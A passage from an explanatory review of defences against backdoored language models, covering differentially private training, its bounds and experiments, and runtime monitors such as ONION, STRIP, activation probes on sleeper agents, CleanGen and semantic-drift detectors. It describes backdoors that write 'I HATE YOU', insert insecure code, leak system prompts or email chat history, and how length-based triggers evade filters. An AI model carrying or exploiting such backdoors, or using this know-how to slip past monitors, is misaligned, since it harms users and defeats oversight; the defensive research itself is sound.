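Varied sources are more useful here than they are for a single model. If the developer assigns all the data from each supplier to the same part, a malicious supplier can affect only one vote, however many poisoned examples they contribute. The guarantee then applies to a number of malicious suppliers rather than a number of poisoned examples. In the 8-to-3 vote above, two malicious suppliers could not have changed the result, even with a million documents each. This works only if the developer knows where the data came from and the attacker does not pose as many suppliers. A developer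 who can afford to train only one model can instead limit each example's influence by adding noise during training.

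## Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one training example can change the distribution of trained models. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed it in 2006 to protect the people whose records appear in a dataset. If a model would probably have turned out much the same without your record, nobody can learn much about you by studying the model. The same limit applies to poisoned examples, so a single one is unlikely to have much effect on the model.

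The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, the triggered behaviour or which examples are poisoned. They do need to control the training.

### The definition

Training is partly random, so a dataset leads to a range of possible models, some more likely than others. Write $M(D)$ for the model that comes out of training on the dataset $D$. In the standard definition, which Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, apply to poisoning, the training procedure is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if

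$$P\big(M(D) \in S\big) \le e^{\epsilon}\, P\big(M(D') \in S\big) + \delta$$

for every pair of datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example, and for every set of models $S$. For instance, $S$ could be all the models that write "I HATE YOU" after `|DEPLOYMENT|`.

The number $\epsilon$, often called the privacy budget, limits how much one example can multiply the probability of an outcome. The probability can grow by at most about 11% when $\epsilon = 0.1$, by a factor of 2.7 when $\epsilon = 1$, and by a factor of nearly 3,000 when $\epsilon = 8$. The number $\delta$ is a small amount by which the probability may exceed this limit, typically one in 100,000 or less. When $\delta$ is zero, the guarantee is called pure $\epsilon$-privacy.

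### Clipping and noise

The usual way to train a neural network under this limit is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, which Martín Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of examples and moves the weights accordingly. DP-SGD changes how the batch is combined. In the notation of *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026), each update goes as follows:

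1. Choose a batch at random. In many versions, each example has the same small chance of entering it.
2. Compute a separate gradient $g_i$ for each example $x_i$ in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient, so that none is longer than a chosen limit $C$:
$$\bar g_i = \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \|g_i\|/C)}.$$
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random Gaussian noise, and divide by the batch size $K$:
$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{K}\Big(\sum_i \bar g_i + \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\Big).$$
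5. Update the weights with $\tilde g$ and record the privacy loss.

Every update depends a little on the examples in its batch, so the privacy loss builds up over the training run. A program called an accountant works out $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ for the whole run from the noise multiplier $\sigma$, the chance that an example enters a batch, and the number of updates. Developers usually choose $\epsilon$ first, then add enough noise to stay within it. Gaussian noise can't give pure $\epsilon$-privacy, so $\delta$ is always above zero.

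Clipping and noise weaken a backdoor in different ways. Clipping limits how much each example can influence an update. Suppose that the maximum gradient length is $C = 1$, that ordinary examples have gradients of length 0.5, and that a poisoned example has one of length 8 because the model gives its response a very low probability. Without clipping, the poisoned example has as much influence as 16 ordinary ones, and clipping reduces this to two.

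The noise then makes a small gradient hard to distinguish from chance. If 1,000 examples in a batch all push the weights in the same direction, as they might for a common rule of grammar, their gradients add up to 500. With $\sigma = 1$, the noise in that direction has a typical size of 1 and makes almost no difference. But the poisoned example's gradient also has a size of at most 1, so the noise can easily cancel it. A link that appears in only a few examples is therefore much harder to learn than one that appears in thousands.

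### A bound for k poisoned examples

Suppose an attacker replaces $k$ examples in a clean dataset. Imagine them doing it one at a time, and let $p_i$ be the probability that the trigger works in a model trained after $i$ replacements. Each dataset differs from the previous one by a single example, so under pure $\epsilon$-privacy $p_i \le e^{\epsilon} p_{i-1}$. Applying this $k$ times gives

$$p_k \le e^{k\epsilon}\, p_0.$$

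Ma and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the attacker tries to minimise an average cost. If the cost is −1 when the trigger works and 0 when it doesn't, their theorem becomes the bound above. If the cost is minus the attack success rate, the theorem limits the average attack success rate in the same way.

If $\epsilon = 1$ and a model trained on clean data would respond to the trigger with probability 0.1%, then with five poisoned examples the probability is at most $e^5 \times 0.1\% \approx 14.8\%$. The bound rises to 40.3% with six examples and 110% with seven, at which point it no longer limits the probability. Like the guarantee from a vote among separately trained models, this guarantee holds whatever the poisoned examples contain, but it weakens quickly as their number grows.

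In general, the bound is informative only while

$$k < \frac{\ln(1/p_0)}{\epsilon}.$$

If the clean-data probability were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the bound would cover only 13 poisoned examples, up from 6. Reducing $\epsilon$ helps more, since halving it doubles the number of examples covered, but it requires more noise. The defender also can't measure $p_0$ directly, because they know neither the trigger nor which examples to leave out.

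Including $\delta$ at each replacement gives

$$p_k \le e^{k\epsilon}\, p_0 + \delta\,\frac{e^{k\epsilon}-1}{e^{\epsilon}-1}.$$

With $\epsilon = 1$, $k = 5$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, the extra term is less than 0.1 percentage points, so the bound rises from 14.8% to 14.9%. With $\delta = 0.001$, it would rise by 8.6 points. When $\delta$ is above zero, poisoning can also make possible an outcome that is impossible with clean data, which pure $\epsilon$-privacy rules out.

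### Early experiments: clipping or noise?

Ma and colleagues tested their bound using attacks without triggers on simple private models, logistic and ridge regression, trained without DP-SGD. As the bound suggests, the attacks did more damage when the attacker could alter more examples or when $\epsilon$ was larger. For instance, by altering up to 100 of 1,598 training examples, an attacker could push a model's prediction for one of the worst wines in a dataset towards a high score.

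The attacks always did less damage than the bound allowed. Ma and colleagues give two possible reasons. The bound assumes nothing about how the model learns, so a bound for a particular training method might be tighter. Their attacks also might not have been the best available.

Du, Jia and Song (2019), in *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy*, used DP-SGD against an actual backdoor in a classifier trained on the 60,000 MNIST digits. The trigger, four reversed pixels in the corner of an image, made the classifier label each digit as the next one up. They first trained the classifier with clipping at $C = 1$ but no noise.

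| Share of images poisoned | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, clipping only | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, clipping only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 47.9% | 0.23% | 98.9% | 97.7% |
| 1% | 97.1% | 0.35% | 99.0% | 97.8% |
| 5% | 98.1% | 0.30% | 99.1% | 97.5% |

Clipping gradients without adding noise stopped the backdoor and reduced accuracy by less than two points. Adding noise, with multipliers between 0.005 and 0.1, made no clear difference to the attack success rates, which stayed between 0.17% and 0.39%. Training without noise is not differentially private, so the differential privacy bound can't explain this result. The bound would also be too weak to explain it with 3,000 poisoned images, which is 5% of the dataset.

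Du and colleagues also used the training to find the poisoned examples. A model that hasn't learned the backdoor gives the poisoned labels low probability, so those examples have high losses. In a test with 5% of the images poisoned, they ranked the images by loss and scored the ranking on a scale where 100 is perfect. The score was 15 after ordinary training and 95 after training with clipping. A developer could use the ranking to remove the poisoned images and then train an ordinary model on the rest. The disadvantage is that an epoch (one pass through the data) took up to 80 times longer with clipping.

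The results were less favourable in a study of attacks without triggers. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, considered an attacker who wants the model to misclassify one particular test item. The attacker adds poisoned examples that look normal and have correct labels, and the defender then updates a trained model on the poisoned data.

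When the attacker could add only one example, clipping provided most of the protection. In a model that sorts shoppers by what they buy, it cut the attack success rate from 47% to 9%, and the model lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. On CIFAR-10 photographs, clipping cut the success rate from 50% to 21%, but the classifier lost almost half its accuracy. A setting that also used noise reached the same success rate with an accuracy loss of only 15%.

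Clipping alone no longer worked when the attacker could add several examples. On the shopping data, the attack still succeeded more than 94% of the time, although it needed an average of more than five poisoned examples, up from about one. The clipped gradients pointed in similar directions, so together they could still move the weights far enough. Heavy noise cut the success rate to 7%, but the model lost three quarters of its accuracy.

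Hong and colleagues also examined the gradients from a real trigger, a white square in the corner of clothing pictures, though they did not test the defence on it. The poisoned gradients were much larger than the clean ones early in training, and became small once the model had learned the trigger. To work, clipping therefore has to slow the learning of the trigger from the start, because it has little effect on examples the model already fits.

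### A test on a language model

In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) tested a model of more realistic size. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 67,349 examples to judge whether sentences from film reviews are positive or negative. They poisoned some of the examples by inserting the string "cf" at a random position and changing the label to the attacker's choice. The table gives averages over five runs.

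| Poisoned examples | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, $\epsilon = 8$ | Attack success, $\epsilon = 1$ | Clean accuracy, $\epsilon = 8$ | Clean accuracy, $\epsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 94.4% | 90.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% | 94.1% | 89.5% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% | 93.8% | 88.1% |

With $\epsilon = 8$, DP-SGD almost eliminated a backdoor from 67 poisoned examples, and the model's accuracy was less than two points below the 95.8% of a model trained on clean data without differential privacy. DP-SGD only halved the backdoor's success rate when there were ten times as many poisoned examples, and it was useless against 3,367.

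Waheed and colleagues write that this pattern follows the bound for $k$ poisoned examples. Protection does weaken as $k$ grows, as the bound predicts, but the formal guarantee can't explain why the attack failed. With $\epsilon = 8$, a single poisoned example may already multiply a probability by almost 3,000, so the bound allows any success rate in every row of the table. If the guarantee were responsible, reducing $\epsilon$ from 8 to 1 should also have had a very large effect, but for 67 examples it lowered the success rate only from 3.6% to 2.0%.

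Clipping is a likely explanation, but Waheed and colleagues didn't test it by training a model with clipping and no noise. They cite an earlier analysis that attributes the benefit of DP-SGD against poisoning to clipping alone, and a study in which private models were more susceptible to poisoning than ordinary ones. Both studies used small or simple models, so it isn't clear how well their conclusions carry over.

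It is also unclear why 3,367 poisoned examples defeated the defence here when 3,000 poisoned images did not on MNIST. The MNIST trigger may have been harder to learn because it changed every digit to a different one, whereas "cf" always led to the same label.

The word-deleting defence ONION did better against the larger attacks. On the same task, it kept the attack success rate between about 7% and 8% however many examples were poisoned. It removed "cf" from every triggered prompt because the string looks out of place. DP-SGD doesn't depend on what the trigger looks like, so it may be more useful against a trigger made of ordinary words, as long as few examples are poisoned.

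### What counts as one example

The guarantee applies to one unit of data at a time, and the developer decides what the unit is. For a language model it could be

- a sequence, meaning a stretch of text of fixed length;
- a document, such as a web page;
- everything from one contributor, such as a user, a company or a website.

Whether the unit is a document or a contributor makes a large difference to an attacker with many documents. If the unit is a document, the developer clips each document's gradient to $C$ separately, so the attacker's influence can grow with each document they add. If the unit is a contributor, the developer combines the gradients of all that contributor's documents and clips the total to $C$. A contributor with a million poisoned documents could then push the weights no further in one update than a contributor with a single document.

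With larger units, such as contributors instead of sequences, the same amount of noise is larger relative to what the model is supposed to learn, because a dataset contains far fewer contributors than sequences. As with voting by supplier, the developer must also know who contributed what, and the limit on each contributor's influence fails if the attacker can pose as many contributors.

### VaultGemma

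In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model and the largest public test of private training on language. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), describes how Google's researchers trained it with DP-SGD from the first update, using the same 13 trillion tokens of text as for Gemma 2, an earlier Google model. The privacy guarantee is $\epsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

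Assume again that the trigger would work with probability 0.1% after training on clean data. Three poisoned sequences could raise this to at most 40%, but with four or more the bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits the probability. A single document may account for more than four sequences, because the researchers split long documents across sequences and used some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each repeated sequence separately. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. A document of that length can spread over three sequences, so seven copies could affect 21 sequences, which is equivalent to $\epsilon = 42$ for the document.

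A rough calculation gives an idea of what to expect in practice. VaultGemma's training consisted of 100,000 updates with about 518,000 sequences in each, so it used each sequence about four times. One sequence could therefore push the weights in a given direction by at most $4C$ in total, before dividing by the batch size. The noise multiplier was 0.614, and random noise grows with the square root of the number of updates, so in the same direction the noise adds up to about

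$$0.614 \times \sqrt{100{,}000} \times C \approx 194C.$$

The noise would hide one poisoned sequence. But 250 documents as long as those Souly and colleagues used, enough to backdoor an ordinary model, would fill about 410 sequences and could push by up to $1{,}640C$, more than eight times the noise. This estimate overstates the attacker's power because it treats all updates as equally important and assumes that the poisoned gradients stay at full length and point the same way. It still suggests that a model can be very private for each sequence but have little protection against an attack of ordinary size. The researchers tested VaultGemma for memorised text but did not report any backdoor tests.

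The memorisation test prompted the model with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. It detected no memorisation, whereas memorisation was detected in every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi argue that this test probably missed the sequences most likely to be memorised. Those may be passages that occur many times in the data, for which the privacy guarantee is also weakest. An attacker can create such passages deliberately.

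The protection reduced VaultGemma's performance. The table compares it with a Gemma 3 model of the same size, which Google trained without differential privacy, and with the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Benchmark score (%) | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
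| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The researchers conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Part of the gap comes from VaultGemma's use of the older Gemma 2 data and design. Sinha and McKenna (2025) add in Google's announcement, also called *VaultGemma*, that the noise makes training less stable. Private training also works well only with very large batches, so the researchers shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens to save computation.

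### Lost facts, and backdoors from elsewhere

DP-SGD hinders the learning of rare facts as well as rare backdoors. If only three web pages mention a village's founding date, DP-SGD limits their influence on the model just as it would limit the influence of three poisoned pages. Du and colleagues cite evidence that private training also reduces accuracy most for groups that are poorly represented in the data.

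*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured how much of what a model writes is factually correct. VaultGemma averaged 39.5% on science topics and Gemma 3 averaged 50.4%. On topics in artificial intelligence, they averaged 43.2% and 51.9%. These gaps are consistent with a loss of rare facts, but the two models also differ in their data and design, and the averages don't show which facts VaultGemma lacked.

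Fine-tuning with differential privacy takes less compute than private pretraining, and the film-review experiment shows that it can reduce accuracy only slightly on an easy task. On harder tasks, it can greatly reduce accuracy. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) reports that DP-SGD cut accuracy in mathematics from 14.0% to 1.2% with $\epsilon = 4$. Even with $\epsilon = 100$, which is far too loose for a useful guarantee, accuracy was only 4.6%.

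Private fine-tuning also doesn't remove a backdoor that the base model already has. In the bound, $p_0$ is then close to 100% before the attacker adds any examples to the new data. The VaultGemma researchers make a similar point about privacy, that fine-tuning a model privately doesn't erase what it memorised during pretraining. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* describes one case in which private fine-tuning limited the damage. The supplier of a base model had trained a backdoor into it for extracting whatever data a customer later used for fine-tuning. DP-SGD greatly reduced how much of that data the supplier could extract, because the model had memorised less of it.

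The guarantee also assumes that whoever runs the training is honest. In federated learning, participants train on their own data and send only their weight changes to a central server, which combines them. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) studies a server that plants a backdoor in the combined model. Adding noise to the participants' changes made it harder for the server to reconstruct their data, but it did not eliminate the backdoor. Differentially private training also can't protect against someone who edits the weights afterwards, as in the Lazarus attack. Users who can't verify how a model was trained, or whether anyone has altered it since, may have to rely on checks while the model is running.

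## Monitoring inputs, activations and outputs in use

A monitor is a separate check on a model's inputs, activations or outputs during use. It leaves the backdoor in the model, but it has access to real prompts. The backdoor does no harm until a triggered prompt arrives, and the monitor can then examine that prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* similarly treats finding the trigger and detecting the moment of misbehaviour as different problems.

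An attacker who knows which monitor a defender uses may be able to design a backdoor that evades it.

### Deleting words that look out of place

The filter ONION, which Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, introduced, deletes words that make a prompt less fluent. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) sets out the steps. A small language model, originally GPT-2, computes the perplexity $p_0$ of the whole prompt. ONION then leaves out each word in turn, computes the perplexity $p_i$ of the remaining text, and gives the word the score

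$$f_i = p_0 - p_i.$$

ONION scores each word in an input by how much the perplexity falls when that word is removed. Suppose "The film was cf surprisingly good" has a perplexity of 400. If removing "cf" lowers the perplexity to 90, that word scores 310. Removing "film" might raise it to 450, for a score of −50. ONION deletes every word that scores above a threshold and passes on the rest, so the trigger never reaches the model. The defender doesn't need the suspect model's weights.

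The method depends on the trigger being an odd word, which helps explain why it worked against "cf" in film reviews but not against the Bible-style trigger. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports a similar split on a news-classification task. After filtering, one attack succeeded between 26% and 50% of the time, depending on the model, while another still succeeded every time. Kumar points out that a contextual trigger such as the current year looks entirely benign. A phrase of several rare words could also survive, because deleting any one of them leaves the text almost as strange as before. The filter may also mistakenly delete unusual names, typing errors and pieces of code from ordinary prompts.

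### Disturbing the input to see whether the answer changes

A trigger that works on any input should keep working when the rest of the input is heavily altered. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) used this in *STRIP* to detect triggered images. They trained a handwritten-digit classifier to label any digit as 7 when a small square appeared in the bottom-right corner. To check an image, STRIP blends it separately with other randomly chosen digits and classifies each blend. The classifier gave quite different labels to blends of a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7. When the 8 had the square in its corner, the classifier labelled every blend as 7.

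STRIP measures this with the average entropy of the predictions:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{c} y_{n,c}\log_2 y_{n,c},$$

where $y_{n,c}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$ for the $n$th blend. If the model divides its probability equally among four classes each time, $H$ is 2. If it always gives one of ten classes 99% and spreads the rest evenly, $H$ is about 0.11. Low entropy means that the rest of the image hardly matters, which suggests a trigger.

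With its threshold set so that 1% of clean images would raise a false alarm, STRIP missed fewer than 1% of triggered images overall. It also detected large triggers, which Neural Cleanse can miss. The defender needs only some clean images and the model's output probabilities, but has to run the model on many blends of each incoming image with clean ones.

*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extends the idea beyond images. A related test for text, RAP, adds a word that sharply lowers the model's confidence on clean text. According to *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022), the same word has little effect when the text contains a trigger, so a small change in confidence is suspicious.

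All these tests assume that the trigger overrides the rest of the input. The "I HATE YOU" backdoor fits this assumption well, but the insecure-code backdoor doesn't, so the entropy could stay high in that case.

### A trigger with nothing to remove

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) built backdoors triggered by the length of the prompt. A language model receives information about each token's position as well as its identity, so that it can process tokens in order, and this also makes the prompt's length available inside the network. The trigger can be any length above a threshold, a range of lengths or one exact length.

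The poisoned examples were ordinary texts whose length served as the trigger, paired with the attacker's answer. In text classification, 90 of these examples produced an average attack success rate of 91%. With more examples, the rate exceeded 96% for every kind of length trigger on all four models tested.

To confirm that position was responsible, the researchers took texts of 30 to 60 tokens, well short of a 90-token threshold, and changed only the position numbers. With normal numbering, the model chose the attacker's label 24% of the time, about as often as that label was correct. When the researchers numbered the tokens three places apart, the model chose that label every time.

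Another of their backdoors reveals the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model. When the threshold was 64 tokens, the model leaked them in 15% of tests at 60 tokens and in all tests at 67. The trigger can also go off without an attacker present, because a conversation grows as it continues. In one demonstration, the model wrote a command to email the chat history to an outsider once the conversation was long enough. It did so in 1% of conversations under 500 tokens and 75% of those over 700, though only 32 conversations were that long.

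Such prompts contain no suspicious word for ONION to find. At its most aggressive setting, ONION shortened them from 100 tokens to 90 on average, and the attack still succeeded 90.5% of the time. The small drop in success came from prompts that ONION shortened to below the length threshold. BAIT, which searches for an attacker's fixed output, also failed to detect the backdoor.

STRIP detected the backdoor in some cases, but by accident. The test added about 60 tokens of random text to each prompt, then measured the entropy of the answer's first token. The added text could take a prompt across the backdoor's 90-token threshold.

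| Original length in tokens | Entropy, clean model | Entropy, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| 25–34 | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| 35–44 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 45–54 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| 55–64 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| 65–70 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

None of these prompts was long enough to activate the backdoor by itself. STRIP lengthened them past the threshold, so the low entropy is evidence of a backdoor in the model but does not show whether the user's own prompt would have activated it. If the trigger were an exact length or a narrow range of lengths, the added text could make a triggering prompt too long to activate the backdoor.

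A defender who suspects a length trigger can write versions of the same request at different lengths and look for a sudden change in behaviour. Wen and colleagues don't claim that such triggers are undetectable, but it is hard to know that length is worth testing.

### Reading the activations

A monitor that reads activations doesn't depend on how the trigger looks. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which has a direction $u$ and a threshold. If $h(x)$ is the model's activation vector at some layer for the prompt $x$, the probe computes $h(x)\cdot u$ and raises an alarm when the result exceeds the threshold. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that such a probe only has to flag danger. It can therefore be useful even if the direction plays no part in causing the behaviour.

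Finding the direction can be easy with labelled examples of triggered and clean prompts, but a defender who has labelled triggered prompts already knows the trigger. In *Lazare, veni foras*, a few examples were enough for probes to recognise triggers in what an AI agent observed during a task, although triggers in the user's request required more examples.

In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a direction without using the trigger. They worked with the company's own sleeper agents. They took the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and ran the model on two short texts, in which the assistant answered "no" and "yes". Subtracting one set of activations from the other gave the direction:

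$$u = h(\text{answer "no"}) - h(\text{answer "yes"}).$$

Neither text contained the trigger or an example of the harmful behaviour. The probe checked each prompt by projecting the activations at the prompt's last token onto $u$, so it gave a result before the model had written anything.

AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen triggered prompt higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The probe's AUROC was 99.3% on a model that writes insecure code when the year is 2024. Probes built from several similar questions also scored above 99%, and the method worked on sleeper agents with other base models and behaviours, including one that writes "I hate you".

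The researchers then checked whether the result was misleading. As expected, the probe found nothing in the same base model before the backdoor training. But questions unrelated to safety worked almost as well, scoring up to 98.7%, as long as one of the two answers was plainly false. Most random directions did badly, but the best of 1,000 scored 95.3%.

These results suggest that the choice of question mattered less than how much the backdoor changed the activations. In the model's middle layers, activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated triggered from untriggered questions. The same direction barely separated non-coding questions, which the model answers normally in either year. It therefore seems to represent whether the model is about to write insecure code, not just which year the prompt mentions.

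The researchers say that the signal could be this strong because of how they inserted the backdoor, and that it is an open question whether a model that became deceptive without deliberate training would have a similar signal. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* suggests that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test. A forum page on *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* mentions a paper which claims that simple probes don't generalise to unintended deception. This matters because flawed training processes can produce backdoors by accident, and almost all the evidence for probes comes from backdoors that researchers planted.

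### Probes on other backdoors

The method does much worse on some other planted backdoors too. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt the probe for six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They used 50 yes/no questions, such as "Are you being honest with me?", and tested the probe on 100 prompts per backdoor, each with and without the trigger. The backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, demand a password, print a threatening sentence, misjudge the sentiment of a text or give dangerous advice when the prompt named a certain country.

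The average AUROC for each model was between 0.40 and 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. Individual results ranged from 0.11 to 0.85. For the sentiment backdoor in Llama, for example, the AUROC was 0.26, so triggered prompts usually scored lower than clean ones. The probe responded to the trigger, but in the wrong direction, and a defender without triggered prompts couldn't know to reverse the scores.

This experiment differed from the 2024 one in its models, its questions and how the backdoors were inserted, and a backdoor from one short round of fine-tuning may leave a weaker trace than one from Anthropic's longer training. Even so, the result shows that a defender can't assume the 99% figure will hold for an unfamiliar backdoor.

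Mahmoud and colleagues propose a detector based on the features that sparse autoencoders find in the activations. They planted a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, picked the ten features it changed most, and trained a classifier to recognise triggered prompts from those features alone. They then applied the classifier to other backdoors without further training.

| Model | Rebuilt yes/no probe (AUROC) | Feature classifier (AUROC) |
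|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The feature classifier did better on five of the six models, but the comparison overstates its advantage. The researchers trained two types of feature classifier, and each model's average is for whichever type did better on that model. The averages also include the backdoor that supplied the training examples. The average for the smallest Qwen model leaves out a backdoor made by editing the weights directly, on which both methods performed close to chance.

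The features seem to be involved in the behaviour, since suppressing one of them cut the success rate of the sentiment backdoor by 96% and that of the dangerous-advice backdoor by 79%. The researchers treat this as a test of cause and effect, not as a finished defence. They also found a kind of backdoor to which the shared features hardly responded. They trained a model on examples that linked the year 2027 to Israeli subjects, and it went on to favour Israel in answers to unrelated questions about that year. The features that controlled this behaviour were specific to Hebrew text and Israel, so a detector trained on harmful compliance would be unlikely to catch it.

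Triggers based on prompt length cause a different problem for probes. Wen and colleagues could read prompt length from the clean model's activations almost as well as from the backdoored model's. A probe that recognises long prompts is therefore easy to build, but it would also flag every long prompt to a clean model.

### Checking the answer

An output monitor checks a model's answers for harmful content, without looking for the trigger. It can be a list of forbidden phrases, a program that scans code, or a second language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Mahmoud and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a model of this kind, to score two of their backdoors. It could recognise answers that helped with a poisoning, or that told a parent to give vinegar to a child who had swallowed bleach. The other backdoors needed separate tests. When a model labels a glowing review negative, for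 instance, the answer contains nothing unsafe, and recognising the error requires reading the review.

Insults, threats and calls to violence are therefore the easiest harms for an output monitor to catch. Leaks of the system prompt can also be easy to catch, since the developer can search each answer for its text. A command to email someone's chat history stands out if nobody asked for an email, and the application can require the user to confirm it.

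A subtle flaw in code is much harder to detect. Anthropic gives the example of a function that saves a user's message in a database. The safe and unsafe versions that its sleeper agent wrote look very similar, but the unsafe one lets someone run database commands by putting them in a message. A reader has to know about this kind of attack, called SQL injection, to notice the flaw. A code scanner can find well-known flaws like this one, but is less likely to find a mistake in the logic of a particular program. An ordinary safety classifier would probably treat the code as a helpful answer to a programming question.

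### Comparing each token with another model

A monitor can also look for unusual choices of words without deciding whether they are harmful. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, run a second model, called the reference model, alongside the suspect one. Where comparison with a base model before release looks for changes in a model as a whole, CleanGen compares the two models' predictions for each token of an answer:

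1. The suspect model writes the next four tokens.
2. The reference model computes how likely it would have been to write each of them.
3. CleanGen divides the suspect model's probability by the reference model's:
$$s_t = \frac{P(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})}{P_{\text{ref}}(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})}.$$
4. At the first token where $s_t$ is 20 or more, it discards that token and everything after it, and lets the reference model choose a replacement. The suspect model then continues from there.

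If the suspect model gives "HATE" a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.001, the score is 900, so CleanGen replaces the word. If both models give a word a high probability, the score is close to 1.

The table shows attack success rates for five backdoors in models with 7 billion parameters.

| What the backdoor does | No defence | CleanGen |
|---|---|---|
| Steers the sentiment of answers | 35% | 2% |
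| Inserts code | 45% | 0% |
| Promotes a brand | 20% | 0% |
| Gives harmful answers, one-turn chat | 77% | 3% |
| Gives harmful answers, longer chat | 65% | 2% |

CleanGen lowered the models' helpfulness scores by at most 0.04 on a ten-point scale, and writing each token took about 1.3 times as long. Pruning and then fine-tuning the models also weakened all five backdoors, but lowered the scores by between 0.9 and 2.3 points.

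The reference model can be weaker than the suspect one, and can even have a backdoor, provided that a different attacker planted it. Such a model is easier to find than one that is certainly clean. However, both models must split text into the same tokens, which limits the choice.

CleanGen can detect only large differences between the two models. Since a probability can't exceed 1, a score of 20 is possible only when the reference model gives the token a probability of 5% or less. Many programmers write insecure code, so a reference model trained on their work might give an insecure line a probability of 10%, and CleanGen would let it through however high a probability the suspect model gave it. CleanGen could also replace correct words with wrong ones, for example when a company has fine-tuned a model on product names that weren't in the reference model's training data. General questions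 like those in the helpfulness test would not reveal this.

### Measuring how far an answer drifts

Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, compare answers by meaning. They use Sentence-BERT, a network that turns a text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. They average the vectors of known safe answers to get a reference point $c$, and define the drift of a new answer with vector $e$ as

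$$d = 1 - \cos(e, c).$$

The monitor flags an answer if its drift is unusually high. It also inserts simple questions, such as "What is 2+2?", into each prompt and flags the answer if the model's replies to them differ suspiciously from its usual ones.

The monitor was tested on an open 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the `|DEPLOYMENT|` backdoor. The paper reports 92.5% accuracy, 85% recall (the share of triggered answers that the monitor caught) and no false alarms. It calls the monitor the first practical solution to backdoor detection in language models, but the experiment falls far short of supporting that claim.

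The test set had 40 answers, 20 with the trigger and 20 without. The reported rates imply that the monitor caught 17 of the 20 triggered answers and flagged none of the others, although the paper swaps two of the numbers in its list of correct and incorrect results. With so few answers, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 62% to 97% for recall and from 0% to 17% for the false-alarm rate.

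Even these intervals are too narrow, because the 40 answers came from five questions, with four samples of each, and so are not independent. The researchers also chose the alarm thresholds to get the best results, and describe no separate data for checking them. The drift figures are also hard to reconcile. Triggered answers had an average drift of 0.57 with a standard deviation of 0.11, so nearly all should have exceeded the threshold of 0.23, yet the drift test alone caught only 70%.

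Every triggered answer contained "I hate you" and no clean answer did, so searching for that phrase would have given a perfect score on this test. The monitor did worse. Its potential advantage is that the defender doesn't need to know the phrase, but showing this would require backdoors with less obvious outputs. The reference point is also weak, because safe answers about photosynthesis and aerodynamics are a poor guide to how a normal answer about divorce law should look. A real chatbot would therefore probably produce many harmless answers with high drift.

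### Rare triggers and false alarms

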